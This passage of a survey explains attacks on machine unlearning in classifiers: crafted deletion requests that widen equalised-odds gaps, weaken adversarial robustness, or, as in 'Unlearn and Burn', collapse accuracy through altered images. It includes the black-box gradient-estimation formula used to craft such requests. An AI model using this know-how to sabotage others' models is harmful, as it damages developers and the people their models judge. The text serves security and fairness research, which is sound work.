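where θᵤ stands for the parameters after the deletions and both losses are measured on the retained data. L_fair is large when the model gives different scores to people in the two groups who have the same true label. L_train is the ordinary training loss, so subtracting it penalises forget sets that make the model inaccurate. The constant λ sets how much accuracy matters to the attacker, and Qian and colleagues set it to 1.

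Like accuracy, the equalised-odds gap has no useful gradient, so L_fair uses the model's raw scores before assigning a label. L_fair compares every pair of students who have the same true label but come from different groups.

Qian and colleagues define two versions of L_fair. The individual loss squares the difference in score for each pair and then averages the squares. The group loss averages the differences and then squares the average. They write that averaging first lets individual differences offset one another, so only a difference between the groups as a whole counts.

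However, the printed formula for the group loss doesn't allow this, because it takes the absolute value of each difference before averaging. Suppose each group contains two students who passed, with scores of 2 and −2. The groups are identical, and the four differences between them are 0, 4, −4 and 0. These average to 0, but their absolute values average to 2, which gives a loss of 4 even though there is no disparity.

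The mistake may be only in the printed formula, since *Fair Machine Unlearning* (Oesterling, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses almost the same loss but keeps the signs. If the code follows the printed version, the search partly rewarded forget sets that spread out everyone's scores. The published results would still measure unfairness, because they report the equalised-odds gap and not the loss.

Both versions also have the same value whichever group gets the higher scores, so an attacker who wanted to harm women in particular would need to change the loss.

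Like the search by Zhao and colleagues, this one adjusts fractional deletion variables. It takes 30 gradient steps. Qian and colleagues run it from four random starting points and keep the result with the highest objective, because a single run may end at a poor choice. Their description doesn't explain how the final fractions become yes-or-no requests. It also sets no limit on the number of deletions, so the only penalty for deleting a great many records comes indirectly, through L_train.

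### How much wider did the gap get?

Qian and colleagues used three datasets:

- OULAD has 21,562 records of Open University students after cleaning, and the model predicts whether they pass or fail.
- Student Performance covers 649 school students, and the model predicts whether their final grade is high or low.
- xAPI-Edu-Data has 480 records from an online learning system, and the model predicts the level of a student's grade.

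The models trained on each dataset were a logistic regression and two small neural networks, one with a single hidden layer and the other with two. The two groups were male and female students.

They compared the attack with deleting random records from everyone, from the minority group only, and from the majority group only. The last two make the comparison better because they test whether picking the right group is enough.

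For logistic regression on Student Performance, the attack's reported "increment ratio" was about 2.1, while all three kinds of random deletion stayed below 0.1. The ratio is presumably the rise in the equalised-odds gap divided by the starting gap, because if it were the new gap divided by the old one, a value below 0.1 would mean that random deletion had removed more than 90% of the gap. On that reading, the attack raised the gap from 0.036 to about 0.11.

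That is close to the rise in the example with groups A and B. It sounds larger as a ratio because the model started out nearly fair. On OULAD, where the logistic regression started with a gap of 0.108, the same absolute rise would give a ratio of only 0.7.

Student Performance is also a small dataset. A test set containing a fifth of the students would have about 130 people. If only ten of them were boys with low grades, changing the prediction for one of those boys could move the gap by 0.05. Qian and colleagues averaged over ten runs, which reduces this noise, but the starting gap still has a standard error of 0.010.

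The comparison with random deletion suggests that the attack found particular records that mattered, rather than just deleting from the right group. Its efficiency can't be determined because the paper gives no deletion budget for removing whole records. A gap of 0.11 would be a serious weakness if it took 10 deletions out of 649, but a much less serious one if it took 300.

These results also come from first-order unlearning, which moves the weights a fixed step along the gradients of the deleted records. By the end of training, the gradients of all the records nearly cancel out, so deleting a random selection barely moves the weights. The search can pick records whose gradients point the same way, which moves the weights further. The size of the change depends on the step size the developer chose, so it may differ from the effect of retraining.

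On Student Performance, Qian and colleagues repeated the attack with three other unlearning methods, including SISA. They report that the gap grew with all three, but show the sizes only in a chart. SISA is the only exact method they tested, and all their results for it come from this small dataset.

### Did accuracy hold?

Qian and colleagues describe the effect on accuracy as minimal, but their figures for removing whole records support this for only some models.

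| Dataset | Model | Starting gap | Accuracy before | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OULAD | Logistic regression | 0.108 | 74.9% | 78.0% |
| | One hidden layer | 0.056 | 84.6% | 78.7% |
| | Two hidden layers | 0.045 | 84.7% | 80.3% |
| Student Performance | Logistic regression | 0.036 | 91.5% | 90.1% |
| | One hidden layer | 0.043 | 92.5% | 91.1% |
| | Two hidden layers | 0.035 | 91.0% | 91.3% |
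| xAPI-Edu-Data | Logistic regression | 0.052 | 82.6% | 76.0% |
| | One hidden layer | 0.047 | 84.6% | 80.8% |
| | Two hidden layers | 0.041 | 82.3% | 81.1% |

On Student Performance, accuracy stayed within 1.5 percentage points of its original level for all three models. Of the other six models, one stayed within that range, one improved by three points, and four lost between 3.8 and 6.7 points. A university would probably investigate if its model's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 78.7% after a round of deletions.

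A larger λ might have kept accuracy closer to its original level, though the gap would probably have grown less, but the paper doesn't report results for other values. It also doesn't report accuracy after the random deletions, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from the choice of records. The strongest evidence that an attack can leave accuracy intact is therefore the Student Performance result, where the gap roughly tripled for the logistic regression while accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

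### Requests that edit a record

Some of the paper's other results come from a different kind of request, which Qian and colleagues call partial unlearning. It changes a record but leaves it in the training data. For example, a student might ask a university to remove their race but keep their grades. In the experiments, however, the attacker can subtract any amount up to a set limit from each field, which effectively lets them choose new values. Such requests have more in common with inserting crafted data than with removing genuine records.

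The paper reports an increment ratio of about 2.0 for this attack on OULAD with logistic regression and a 20% budget. That would raise the gap from 0.11 to about 0.32, much wider than after the whole-record attack on Student Performance. The tests on poverty and disability instead of gender also used only edited records.

The accuracy figures for edited records are unreliable. For logistic regression and the smaller network, the OULAD and xAPI-Edu-Data figures, including the standard errors, are identical to two decimal places at budgets of 5% and 25%. At 15%, the averages differ but the standard errors still match. Two datasets of such different sizes would almost never match this closely by chance, so at least one set of figures is probably a copying error. The paper seems to have appeared only as a preprint, with no published version that could show which figures are right. The figures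 for removing whole records don't have this problem.

Qian and colleagues also tested whether an attack works on a model the attacker can't see. Requests prepared on a logistic regression had increment ratios of 1.14 and 1.19 against the two neural networks, a little over half of their effect on the logistic regression. But these requests also edited records. For whole-record deletion, the paper tests transfer only between unlearning methods, on Student Performance. It reports that requests prepared for one method also worked against the others, including SISA, but the text gives no numbers.

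### What happens when one group leaves at random?

An attacker might not need a search if persuading enough members of one group to leave would widen the gap. The gap could also widen without an attacker, when a group has its own reasons to distrust an organisation. The studies differ on how much harm this does, and in one case the model became fairer.

Zhao and colleagues randomly deleted up to half of the white defendants, who are the minority, from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants that researchers use to train models to predict who will reoffend. The model became less fair, with increases in both the demographic parity gap and the equalised-odds gap. The values appear only in a chart, where they seem to lie roughly between 0.25 and 0.35, so even before any deletion this model was far less fair than the student models.

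The main text doesn't give the model's accuracy. The chart shows that the gap can widen, but it doesn't compare these deletions with deleting the same number of black defendants or of defendants in general, so it doesn't show that the choice of group widened the gap.

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair*, ran a broader test and found a much smaller effect on fairness. They trained a small neural network on COMPAS, on Adult (a census dataset used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year), and on a dataset of bank customers. They then deleted half of the privileged group or half of the unprivileged group, defined by sex, race or age, and measured fairness in four ways that included both gaps. After full retraining, fairness changed only slightly, and accuracy and a related score, F1, changed by less than 5%. Deleting between 1% and 20% of the records at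 random from the whole dataset had no clear effect on fairness.

One likely reason is that deleting half of a large group still leaves a lot of data. Oesterling and colleagues report that about 10% of the people in Adult belong to the racial minority. Zhang and colleagues trained on about 39,000 people, so if they defined the groups in a similar way, roughly 2,000 minority records would remain after losing half. In the hospital example, only 100 patients from the minority remained, and the disease looked different in them, so the majority's records couldn't make up for the missing ones. In Adult, if income depends on education and working hours in much the same way in both groups, the majority's records can help the model predict incomes in the minority.

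The unlearning method made some difference to fairness. Under SISA, a developer who can guess which people are likely to ask for deletion can put them all in the same shards, so that fewer models need retraining. With this arrangement, SISA did best in nine of ten comparisons of disparate impact, the ratio between the groups' rates of favourable predictions. Zhang and colleagues leave the cause to future research. The arrangement also depends on the developer guessing correctly, which an attacker could try to prevent.

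Oesterling and colleagues deleted records at random from either the racial minority or the racial majority in COMPAS, Adult and a survey of American high-school students. On Adult, ordinary logistic regression models became fairer as more minority records were deleted. They find this unsurprising, since removing outliers can improve a model. If race was one of the inputs, the models may also have become fairer because they had few minority records from which to learn a separate adjustment for race, and so treated the two groups more alike.

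Random deletions from one group can therefore widen the gap, barely change it or narrow it. To be sure of widening it, an attacker has to choose individual records, or at least test the plan on a substitute model first. In Qian and colleagues' main example, both kinds of random deletion from a single group stayed below a ratio of 0.1.

Even a small initial effect could grow. Oesterling and colleagues point out that if deletions make a model worse for one group, more people in that group may want their data deleted, which would make the model worse still. None of these experiments simulates this feedback.

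### Unlearning with a fairness penalty

A developer can also train the model to be fair and preserve that training when records are deleted. Oesterling and colleagues do this by adding a penalty, γ·L_fair, to the training loss, where γ sets the weight given to fairness. The developer uses the penalty to lower L_fair, which Qian and colleagues' attacker tries to raise.

The penalty complicates fast unlearning. Many approximate methods assume that the training loss is a sum with one term per record, so that they can remove the deleted record's term and correct for it. L_fair pairs each record with every record from the other group that has the same label, so deleting one record removes all of its pairs.

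For logistic regression, the structure is simpler than it looks. Each score is the product of a person's features x and the weights θ, so the whole penalty can be written as

**L_fair = (vᵀθ)², where v = (1/(n_A n_B)) Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ).**

The sum runs over all pairs (i, j) with the same label, where i is in group A and j is in group B, and n_A and n_B are the group sizes. Deleting a record changes v, so the update has to account for that change as well as for the deleted record's ordinary loss.

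Oesterling and colleagues collect both effects in a vector Δ and update the model in one step to θ̂ + H⁻¹Δ, where H is the Hessian of the full loss on the retained data. They also add random noise to the training loss, which hides the small remaining difference between the updated model and a retrained one. The method was 2 to 20 times as fast as retraining.

Oesterling and colleagues tested their method with random deletions of up to 20% of the records, and with deletions from one group only. The updated models stayed close to models retrained with the same penalty, and they had smaller equalised-odds gaps than the ordinary models, even on Adult, where the ordinary models had improved. But when the deletions were minority records equal to 10% of Adult, which is nearly the whole minority, the results varied widely from run to run, because too few minority records remained for the penalty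 to estimate the disparity between groups.

The penalty can also miss unfairness caused by deletions, because it adds the signed differences for positives and negatives together. Suppose the deletions make the model score group B's positives too low and its negatives too high. If the two effects are equally large and involve the same number of pairs, they cancel and the penalty is zero, but the equalised-odds gap would still grow. Separate penalties for positives and negatives would avoid this cancellation.

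### What the fairness guarantee covers

Oesterling and colleagues prove that the equalised-odds gap of the updated model is at most the gap of a model retrained with the fairness penalty, plus a term that shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. The guarantee therefore limits only the unfairness added by updating the model instead of retraining it. If an attacker finds records whose removal makes even the retrained model unfair, the updated model may be just as unfair without violating the guarantee.

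The guarantee is also weaker for small groups. It depends on how close the update comes to the best parameters for the retained data, and the bound on that error for one deleted record is proportional to

**(2g + 8‖θ̂‖(n − 1)/n_g²)²,**

where n is the number of training records, n_g is the size of the deleted person's group, ‖θ̂‖ is the length of the weight vector and g limits the size of the loss gradient. For logistic regression, g is 1. With 10,000 records and weights of length 1, the expression is about 4 if the group has 5,000 members and about 100 if it has 100. The bound is therefore about 25 times as loose for the group whose losses are hardest to see in the overall accuracy. The developer then has to add more noise, which costs accuracy, or accept a weaker guarantee. For small datasets, Oesterling and colleagues also adapt a tighter bound that the developer calculates from the actual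 data.

These results cover linear models such as logistic regression. *GUIC* (Wang, Liu and Zhang, 2026) proposes a method for models trained on graphs, such as networks of linked people. The method combines certified unlearning with individual fairness, which requires a model to treat similar people similarly.

It is still unclear how well a fairness penalty would withstand a deliberate attack. Oesterling and colleagues chose the records to delete at random within each group, and Qian and colleagues attacked models trained without a penalty. A direct test would be to run Qian and colleagues' search against a model trained with the penalty, then retrain the model after the deletions. The write-up would need to include the deletion budget, the fairness gap and the accuracy for each group.

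## Can deletions make a model easier to fool with altered inputs?

Developers usually measure accuracy on unaltered inputs. A model can keep that accuracy, even within each group, yet become easy to fool with small changes to its inputs. Adversarial robustness is the ability to withstand such changes. Its usual measure is robust accuracy at a radius r, the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly no matter how someone alters them within a distance r.

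A linear model labels an input x by the sign of a score, θᵀx + b. The distance from x to the decision boundary is |θᵀx + b| / ‖θ‖, so x counts towards robust accuracy if the model labels it correctly and this distance is greater than r.

Robust accuracy can rarely be calculated exactly for a neural network, so researchers attack the network and count its errors on the altered inputs. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, and the AutoAttack library contains stronger attacks. An attack can miss alterations that would fool the network, so the measured figure is an upper limit on true robust accuracy.

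Deletions can also make a model less accurate on shifted data, meaning untampered inputs from conditions that differ from those in training, such as scans from another hospital's machines.

### How a deletion moves the boundary

Suppose a maximum-margin classifier separates negative training points at −4, −3 and −1 from positive ones at 1, 3 and 4. It puts its boundary at 0, halfway between the closest points of the two classes. If someone deletes the point at 1, the closest positive point is now the one at 3, and the boundary moves to 1.

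| Test point | Correct label | Distance to boundary before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | Negative | 3 | 4 |
| −1.2 | Negative | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 1.2 | Positive | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | Positive | 3 | 2 |

The model labels all four test points correctly before and after the deletion, so ordinary accuracy stays at 100%. But robust accuracy at radius 0.5 falls from 100% to 75%, because an attacker can now move the point at 1.2 across the boundary.

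The result depends on the radius. At a radius of 1.5, robust accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, because the point at −1.2 is now more than 1.5 from the boundary and the point at 1.2 was already within 1.5 of it before the deletion. A study that reports a single radius could miss the damage or even find an improvement. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) avoids this by plotting the share of points further than τ from the boundary for many values of τ.

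Here too, the harm depends on which points are deleted. Deleting any one of the four outer training points changes nothing, and deleting both −1 and 1 returns the boundary to 0, so the second deletion undoes the harm of the first.

### Deleting the exceptions to a misleading pattern

A model can also become fragile when it loses the examples that limited its reliance on a misleading cue. Suppose the training set has 1,000 pictures of cows, 950 on grass and 50 on sand, and 1,000 pictures of camels, 50 on grass and 950 on sand. A simple classifier treats the animal's shape and the background as independent evidence and adds their log-odds. The background counts for ln(950/50) = 2.94. If the shape always contributes 4 in favour of the right animal, a cow on sand scores 4 − 2.94 = 1.06, and the classifier gets it right.

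An attacker then deletes exceptions, meaning cows on sand and camels on grass, in equal numbers.

| Total deletions | Exceptions left per class | Weight of background | Score of a cow on sand | Accuracy, same mix of backgrounds | Accuracy, half the backgrounds unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 2.94 | 1.06 | 100% | 100% |
| 50 (2.5%) | 25 | 3.64 | 0.36 | 100% | 100% |
| 66 (3.3%) | 17 | 4.02 | −0.02 | 95% | 50% |
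| 90 (4.5%) | 5 | 5.25 | −1.25 | 95% | 50% |

After 50 deletions, the classifier still labels every picture in both test sets correctly, but its score for a cow on sand has fallen by two thirds, so a smaller alteration to the picture would change the label. After 66 deletions, it gets every exception wrong, and accuracy falls by five percentage points on the usual mix of pictures and by 50 on the shifted one. Deleting 66 pictures at random would remove only about three exceptions.

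Researchers do not appear to have published a direct test on a real network, which would delete only the exceptions, retrain, and measure accuracy on shifted data. The closest evidence is in *Group-Robust Machine Unlearning*, which finds that when most of the data to be deleted comes from one group, such as an ethnicity or gender, the model's performance on that group can degrade. Its remedy for exact unlearning is to reweight the retained data. In the example, counting each of the 17 remaining exceptions about 2.9 times would restore the original balance. If the attacker had deleted all 50, there would be no exceptions left to reweight.

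The misleading cue may also be too faint for people to notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), researchers rewrote every training image to keep only the features that a robust model relied on. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with good accuracy on both normal and attacked inputs. A control set, built in the same way from a non-robust model, gave good accuracy on normal inputs but almost no robustness. The training data alone can therefore make a large difference to robustness. But deletion gives an attacker much less control over the data than rewriting every image, so we can't infer from this experiment how much of that difference an attacker could achieve.

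### Scoring points by their effect on robustness

An attacker can find harmful deletions by using the ordinary influence score with g set to the total loss on altered validation inputs. This gives each training point a robustness score, and the attacker requests deletion of the points with the highest scores.

Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2024), in *What Data Benefits My Classifier?*, used this score for the opposite purpose, removing the points with the most negative scores to make logistic regression models more robust. Removing ten such points from a toy dataset of 150 training points raised accuracy on altered inputs from 0.01 to 0.42. They also removed up to 5% of the training data from four real datasets of census records, bank customers, faces and online comments. Accuracy on altered inputs improved significantly on all four, while random removal did not help.

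The jump to 0.42 sounds more impressive than it is because of how they altered the inputs. They moved each validation point x straight towards the boundary and slightly past it, however far that was, to a new point x̃:

**x̃ = x − γ · (θ̂ᵀx + b)/(θ̂ᵀθ̂) · θ̂, with γ > 1.**

This multiplies the point's score by 1 − γ, which is negative, so every correct label becomes wrong and every wrong one correct. An accuracy of 0.01 is expected if the original model misclassified one of the 100 validation points. The altered points lie close to the old boundary, so a small shift of the boundary puts many of them back on the right side. An attacker who applied the same formula to the new model would fool it on nearly every input again.

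A saboteur therefore needs a different goal, such as raising the loss on inputs altered within a fixed radius. They would also have to recompute the alterations after each large change to the model, since the old ones may no longer be the most damaging.

Such an attack might not show up in ordinary accuracy. In *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning*, Qiao, Ding and colleagues (2025) retrained a linear model on the Adult census dataset, leaving out each training point in turn. The effect on the loss for altered inputs had a correlation of only −0.16 with the effect on ordinary test loss. The influence scores predicted the retrained results very closely for logistic regression and for the last layer of a small neural network.

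Because the correlation is so weak, an attacker should be able to find many points whose removal harms robustness but not accuracy. They could look for a forget set with a high total robustness score and almost no total effect on ordinary loss. Qiao and colleagues solve a similar problem for a developer who wants to improve robustness without letting predicted ordinary loss rise. However, they give points fractional weights, which a deletion request can't do. Their experiment also removed one point at a time and altered the inputs in the same way as Chhabra and colleagues. It supports the idea of a hidden attack but doesn't show that one works at a fixed radius.

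### Easy and hard examples

Developers who want a robust network usually use adversarial training, which alters the training images so that the network learns to label them correctly anyway. *Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training* (2024) points out that such a network depends on its data differently than one trained without these alterations. The most damaging points to delete may therefore differ too.

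Some evidence comes from attempts to make adversarial training take less computation. In *Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning*, Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues (2022) dropped part of CIFAR-10 early in training and averaged the results over 30 runs. The loss-based version dropped equal numbers of the lowest-loss and highest-loss images.

| CIFAR-10 images dropped | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
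|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 44.6% |
| 20% at random | 73.3% | 39.6% |
| 20% by loss | 70.7% | 37.8% |
| 60% at random | 64.0% | 33.5% |
| 60% by loss | 50.6% | 25.3% |

Even deleting a random fifth of the data lowered robust accuracy by five points. Part of that drop may come from shorter training, since a smaller dataset means fewer updates per pass. The network had also seen the deleted images at the start, so this was not quite the same as retraining without them.

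Choosing images by loss did more harm, but ordinary accuracy also fell, so a developer would notice. Kaufmann and colleagues also tried removing the easiest and hardest images separately. Removing only the easiest, those with the lowest loss, badly damaged accuracy on both ordinary and altered images, while removing only the hardest mainly reduced ordinary accuracy.

Hard training examples can even reduce robustness. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (2021) found that removing the 20% of CIFAR-10 images ranked lowest in quality for adversarial training raised robust accuracy and lowered ordinary accuracy in most settings. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proves that, in a mathematical model of adversarial training, having more hard training examples raises ordinary accuracy on hard test examples but lowers robust accuracy on them.

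An attacker who wants to lower ordinary accuracy might look for rare, memorised examples, as in Feldman and Zhang's experiments. But deleting hard examples from the training data of an adversarially trained network could make it more robust. Deleting easy examples reduces robustness, but the harm is noticeable. To hide it, an attacker would need to rank examples more finely than easy or hard.

### Robustness after ordinary unlearning

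Two studies from 2025 measured robustness after unlearning, but neither chose the deleted data to cause harm. Tran and Woo (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness in Machine Unlearning*, deleted every truck image from CIFAR-10, a tenth of the training data. They compared retraining with five approximate unlearning methods on ResNet50 and a small vision transformer (ViT), then attacked the resulting models with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

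| Method | ResNet50: ordinary | ResNet50: attacked | ViT: ordinary | ViT: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Continued training on retained data | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Boundary Shrink | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Random Labels | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| SalUn | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| SCRUB | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

Ordinary accuracy here means test accuracy on the nine remaining classes. After SCRUB, the ResNet50 was four points less accurate than the retrained network by this measure and 33 points less accurate under attack, so someone checking only ordinary accuracy would have missed most of the difference.

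The gap comes from how the approximate methods update the weights, not from the missing trucks, since the retrained network was trained without them too. Tran and Woo conclude that these methods make models more vulnerable, but they don't report the original model's accuracy under attack, so their figures can't show how deleting the trucks and retraining affected the network's robustness.

The attack on ResNet50 changed each pixel by only 0.001. An ordinary image file has 256 brightness levels, and on any usual scale this change is less than half of one level, so saving the altered picture would round it away. The attack on the ViT was ten times as large, so the two networks' results aren't directly comparable.

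Liang and Li studied whether longer training helps in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners* (2025). Grokking is a sudden improvement on new inputs long after a network has fitted its training data. They took networks from before and after this improvement and used approximate methods to unlearn 15% to 50% of the images in two CIFAR-10 classes. After gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set, the grokked ResNet had an accuracy of 0.181 under the strongest attack, compared with 0.112 for the earlier one. With a second method, which also lowers the loss on retained data, the figures were 0.018 and 0.010.

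These results compare two starting points after unlearning. The robustness table includes no original or retrained model, so it can't show how much robustness the deletions removed. Random guessing among ten classes would give an accuracy of 0.10, so most of these networks had little robustness left to compare. The paper's text also mentions PGD, but the table is for FGSM, a weaker attack.

### Requests designed to reduce robustness

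At least one paper, *Rethinking Adversarial Robustness in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, targets robustness directly. Its Adversarial Unlearning Attack (AdvUA) generates a small fraction of malicious unlearning requests. The abstract reports a significant reduction in adversarial robustness compared with the original model and describes the vulnerability as especially relevant to adversarially robust models. That is plausible because such models have more robustness to lose. By comparison, Tran and Woo's retrained ResNet50 already failed on about half of its test images after changes too small to store in an image file.

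AdvUA provides evidence for a threat that the margin example only suggested, but we can't tell from a comparison with the original model how much of the lost robustness comes from the choice of points. Kaufmann and colleagues found that random deletion also reduces robustness, though deleting a small random fraction would probably do much less harm than deleting the 20% they removed. The unlearning method could also account for some of the loss, as it did for the trucks.

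Adversarial training makes that last problem harder. *MUter Machine Unlearning on Adversarially Trained Models* (2023) explains that the model's weights and the alterations to its training images depend on each other. Deleting one image changes the weights, which changes the most damaging alterations to all the other images, which changes the weights again. An update that uses only the direct curvature of the loss misses the effect of the changed alterations, as does an influence score that holds the alterations fixed. An attacker's ranking based on such scores may therefore be less accurate for the models that have the most robustness to lose.

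## How much of the damage comes from the unlearning algorithm?

Many of the attacks on single predictions, fairness and robustness targeted approximate unlearning. In these tests, a model can get worse because it lacks the deleted data or because the update changed its weights badly. A developer can avoid the bad weights with a better update, but that update can't replace the missing data.

### Splitting the harm in two

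Let U(S) be the model that the developer's update produces for the forget set S. The total harm is g(U(S)) − g(A(D)). Adding and subtracting g(A(D ∖ S)), the value for a retrained model, splits this harm into two parts:

**g(U(S)) − g(A(D)) = [g(A(D ∖ S)) − g(A(D))] + [g(U(S)) − g(A(D ∖ S))].**

The first bracket is the data loss, the harm that retraining would also cause. The second is the algorithm error, the further harm or benefit of updating the model instead of retraining it. Exact unlearning has an average algorithm error of zero because the updated and retrained models have the same distribution.

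An experiment that tests only an approximate method measures the combined damage from losing the data and from the algorithm's error. If accuracy falls by 20 points, the data loss could account for 19 of them or for only one. The two causes are even harder to separate when attackers simulate the update while choosing which data to delete, because their search tends to select forget sets that the update handles badly. Zhao and colleagues searched in this way and tested four approximate methods and SISA, but not plain retraining. To separate the causes, an experiment needs to measure the harm from the chosen forget set and from a random one of the same size, under both retraining and the update.

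The algorithm error can reduce or increase the harm. In the earlier example of eight 0s and two 5s, retraining without the 5s lowers the mean from 1 to 0. A second-order update lowers it only to 0.2, so the error reduces the harm. Gradient ascent, which repeatedly raises the loss on the deleted points, also gives 0.2 after one step of size 0.1. But it gives −0.76 after two steps and −1.91 after three, although no subset of these ten numbers has a negative mean.

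### How the updates work

Gradient ascent changes the parameters to θ + τΣ∇ℓ(x), where the sum runs over the forget set and τ is the step size. The updates don't automatically stop at the retrained model, so the developer has to choose a suitable step size and number of steps. Some versions add a term that keeps the loss on the retained data low, or keeps the predictions on those data close to the original ones.

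First-order unlearning can also swap each deleted point x for a harmless replacement x̃. The new parameters are

**θ − τ(Σ∇ℓ(x̃) − Σ∇ℓ(x)).**

Second-order unlearning uses the inverse Hessian in place of τ. *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used images of random noise as replacements.

Relabelling gives the deleted points random labels and then trains the model further, so that it stops predicting their true labels. Cianfarani and Cohen's version, called Relabel, also trains on the retained data with their correct labels. Hu and colleagues train only on the relabelled points and warn that information about those points may remain in the weights.

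SCRUB uses the original model as a "teacher" for a "student" model. It trains the student to behave like the teacher in general, but to give answers on the forget set that are uncorrelated with the teacher's.

SISA retrains only the models for the affected shards. This is exact relative to a fresh run of the same sharded training, but only if the deletion requests don't depend on models the developer has already published. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* showed that the guarantee can fail when they do. Published models can reveal how the developer randomly split the data, so an attacker can choose requests based on that split, whereas a fresh run would use a new one.

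Gradient ascent, first- and second-order unlearning, and relabelling are approximate methods that calculate the update from the contents of the requested points. Retraining and SISA use a request only to identify which records to leave out. An attacker who can alter the contents of a request therefore has much more power over the approximate methods.

### The same requests under Relabel and SCRUB

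Cianfarani and Cohen repeated their deletion of 9,000 CIFAR-10 pictures using Relabel and SCRUB instead of retraining. With both methods, accuracy rose after the first 1,000 deletions, no matter which requester had chosen them. They attribute the rise to fine-tuning, which trains the original model for longer. Accuracy started to fall only in later rounds, once enough pictures had been deleted.

Results with Relabel were similar to those with retraining. The single Shapley ranking did slightly more harm than random deletion, and the recomputed ranking did much more. But the adaptive requesters that ranked pictures by loss or by how easily an outsider could detect them appeared to do less harm than random deletion, unlike under retraining.

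Under SCRUB, by contrast, accuracy fell only slightly or not at all after the initial rise. The single Shapley ranking did not appear to reduce accuracy even after 9,000 deletions. A gap between the single and recomputed rankings opened after about 3,000 deletions, but it was much smaller than under the other two methods.

The single ranking allows the cleanest comparison because the requester fixes it before any update and can submit the same forget set to every method. Under retraining, it lowered accuracy by about six points. If SCRUB lost no accuracy, its algorithm error was about −6 points, which cancelled the loss from removing the data. The recomputed ranking allows a less clean comparison because the requester ranks the pictures again after each update and may choose different ones under SCRUB.

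Cianfarani and Cohen suggest that some approximate methods may resist adaptive requests better than others, but they don't explain SCRUB's small losses and call for more research. SCRUB may preserve what the original model learned from the retained data, or it may leave some of the deleted pictures' influence in place. A developer who ignored every request would lose no accuracy either, so high accuracy after an attack is a good result only if the model has forgotten the data. Testing whether an outsider can still detect the deleted pictures would help distinguish these possibilities. Fine-tuning the original model for the same length of time with no deletions would show how much of the effect comes from extra training.

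### When ten genuine images are enough

In *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found a large positive algorithm error with requests that named only genuine training images. They drew 3,000 random forget sets of ten CIFAR-10 images and used gradient ascent to unlearn each one. The most harmful set left the network with a 30.9% error on the retained images, compared with 3.8% for a normal set.

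Ten images are 0.02% of the training data, so retraining without them should make almost no difference. Huang and colleagues also tried exact unlearning with 500 random forget sets of each size. They found the model became slightly more vulnerable as the forget sets grew, because exact unlearning then excludes more data. So errors from the unlearning algorithm probably cause nearly all of the 27-point gap under gradient ascent.

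Gradient ascent was most vulnerable to small forget sets, probably in part because ten random images are more likely than 100 to have gradients that all push the weights in a harmful direction. But 3,000 random draws cover almost none of the possible sets of 100, so a more deliberate search might find harmful sets of that size too.

### Requests that name altered images

The main attack in *Unlearn and Burn* uses training images with slightly altered pixels, which the attacker asks the developer to unlearn. The attacker has some of the training data and knows the unlearning algorithm. In the white-box version, they can also see the model's weights, so they can calculate how each pixel affects the loss on the retained data after the update. They then change the pixels in the direction that raises this loss most.

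In the black-box version, the attacker sees only values of the loss. They add a small random change Δ to the images X, subtract the same change from another copy, and compare the results:

**∇L(X) ≈ ½ [L(X + Δ) − L(X − Δ)] Δ.**

Here L(X) is the loss on the retained data after the developer has unlearned X. This black-box setting gives the attacker a lot of access, because each estimate needs at least two trial updates of the original model and a 1,000-step attack needs thousands. A real service that processed each request once wouldn't allow these trials, although an attacker could run them on a substitute model.

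The table shows how many more percentage points of test accuracy the networks lost with altered images than with the originals. Each figure is an average over five starting sets, with the attack settings that worked best.

| Images in the request | CIFAR-10: white-box | CIFAR-10: black-box | ImageNet: white-box | ImageNet: black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80.2 | 35.6 | 34.6 | 62.4 |
| 20 | 82.3 | 24.7 | 69.3 | 53.8 |
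| 50 | 80.8 | 14.2 | 86.2 | 50.4 |
| 100 | 81.5 | 10.1 | 88.3 | 23.7 |

Gradient ascent on ten unaltered CIFAR-10 images left test accuracy at about 87%, whereas the white-box attack reduced it to well below the 10% expected from guessing. On ImageNet, results for ten images varied widely between starting sets, which may be why the black-box attack did better there.

The abstract of the 2024 version gives a lower black-box test accuracy for CIFAR-10, 8.5%. That doesn't match the detailed results, in which the largest fall was 38 points, to roughly 49%. The detailed figures are probably safer to use.

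Huang and colleagues also tested deletion requests for images that started as random pixels. With ten such images, the black-box attack lowered accuracy on the retained CIFAR-10 data by 67 points. None of the images had been in the training set, so retraining without them would have removed no data, and the whole drop was algorithm error.

### Why small changes can reverse a model

Huang and colleagues prove that the attack can work even when the unlearning update is exact for genuine points. They use a linear model whose weights are the sum of y·x over the training data, where each label y is 1 or −1. To unlearn a point, the developer subtracts its y·x from the weights. For a genuine point, this gives exactly the same weights as retraining without it.

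If the attacker submits x + δ instead of x, the developer subtracts an extra y·δ. The attacker can choose each δ so that all the extra terms push against the trained weights. In the proof, each point has length about 1 and the points are nearly at right angles to one another, so the sum of n points has length about √n. If each change has length ε, m altered points push the weights back by mε. The model starts to get the retained points wrong once mε exceeds roughly √n, so the attacker needs about √n/ε points.

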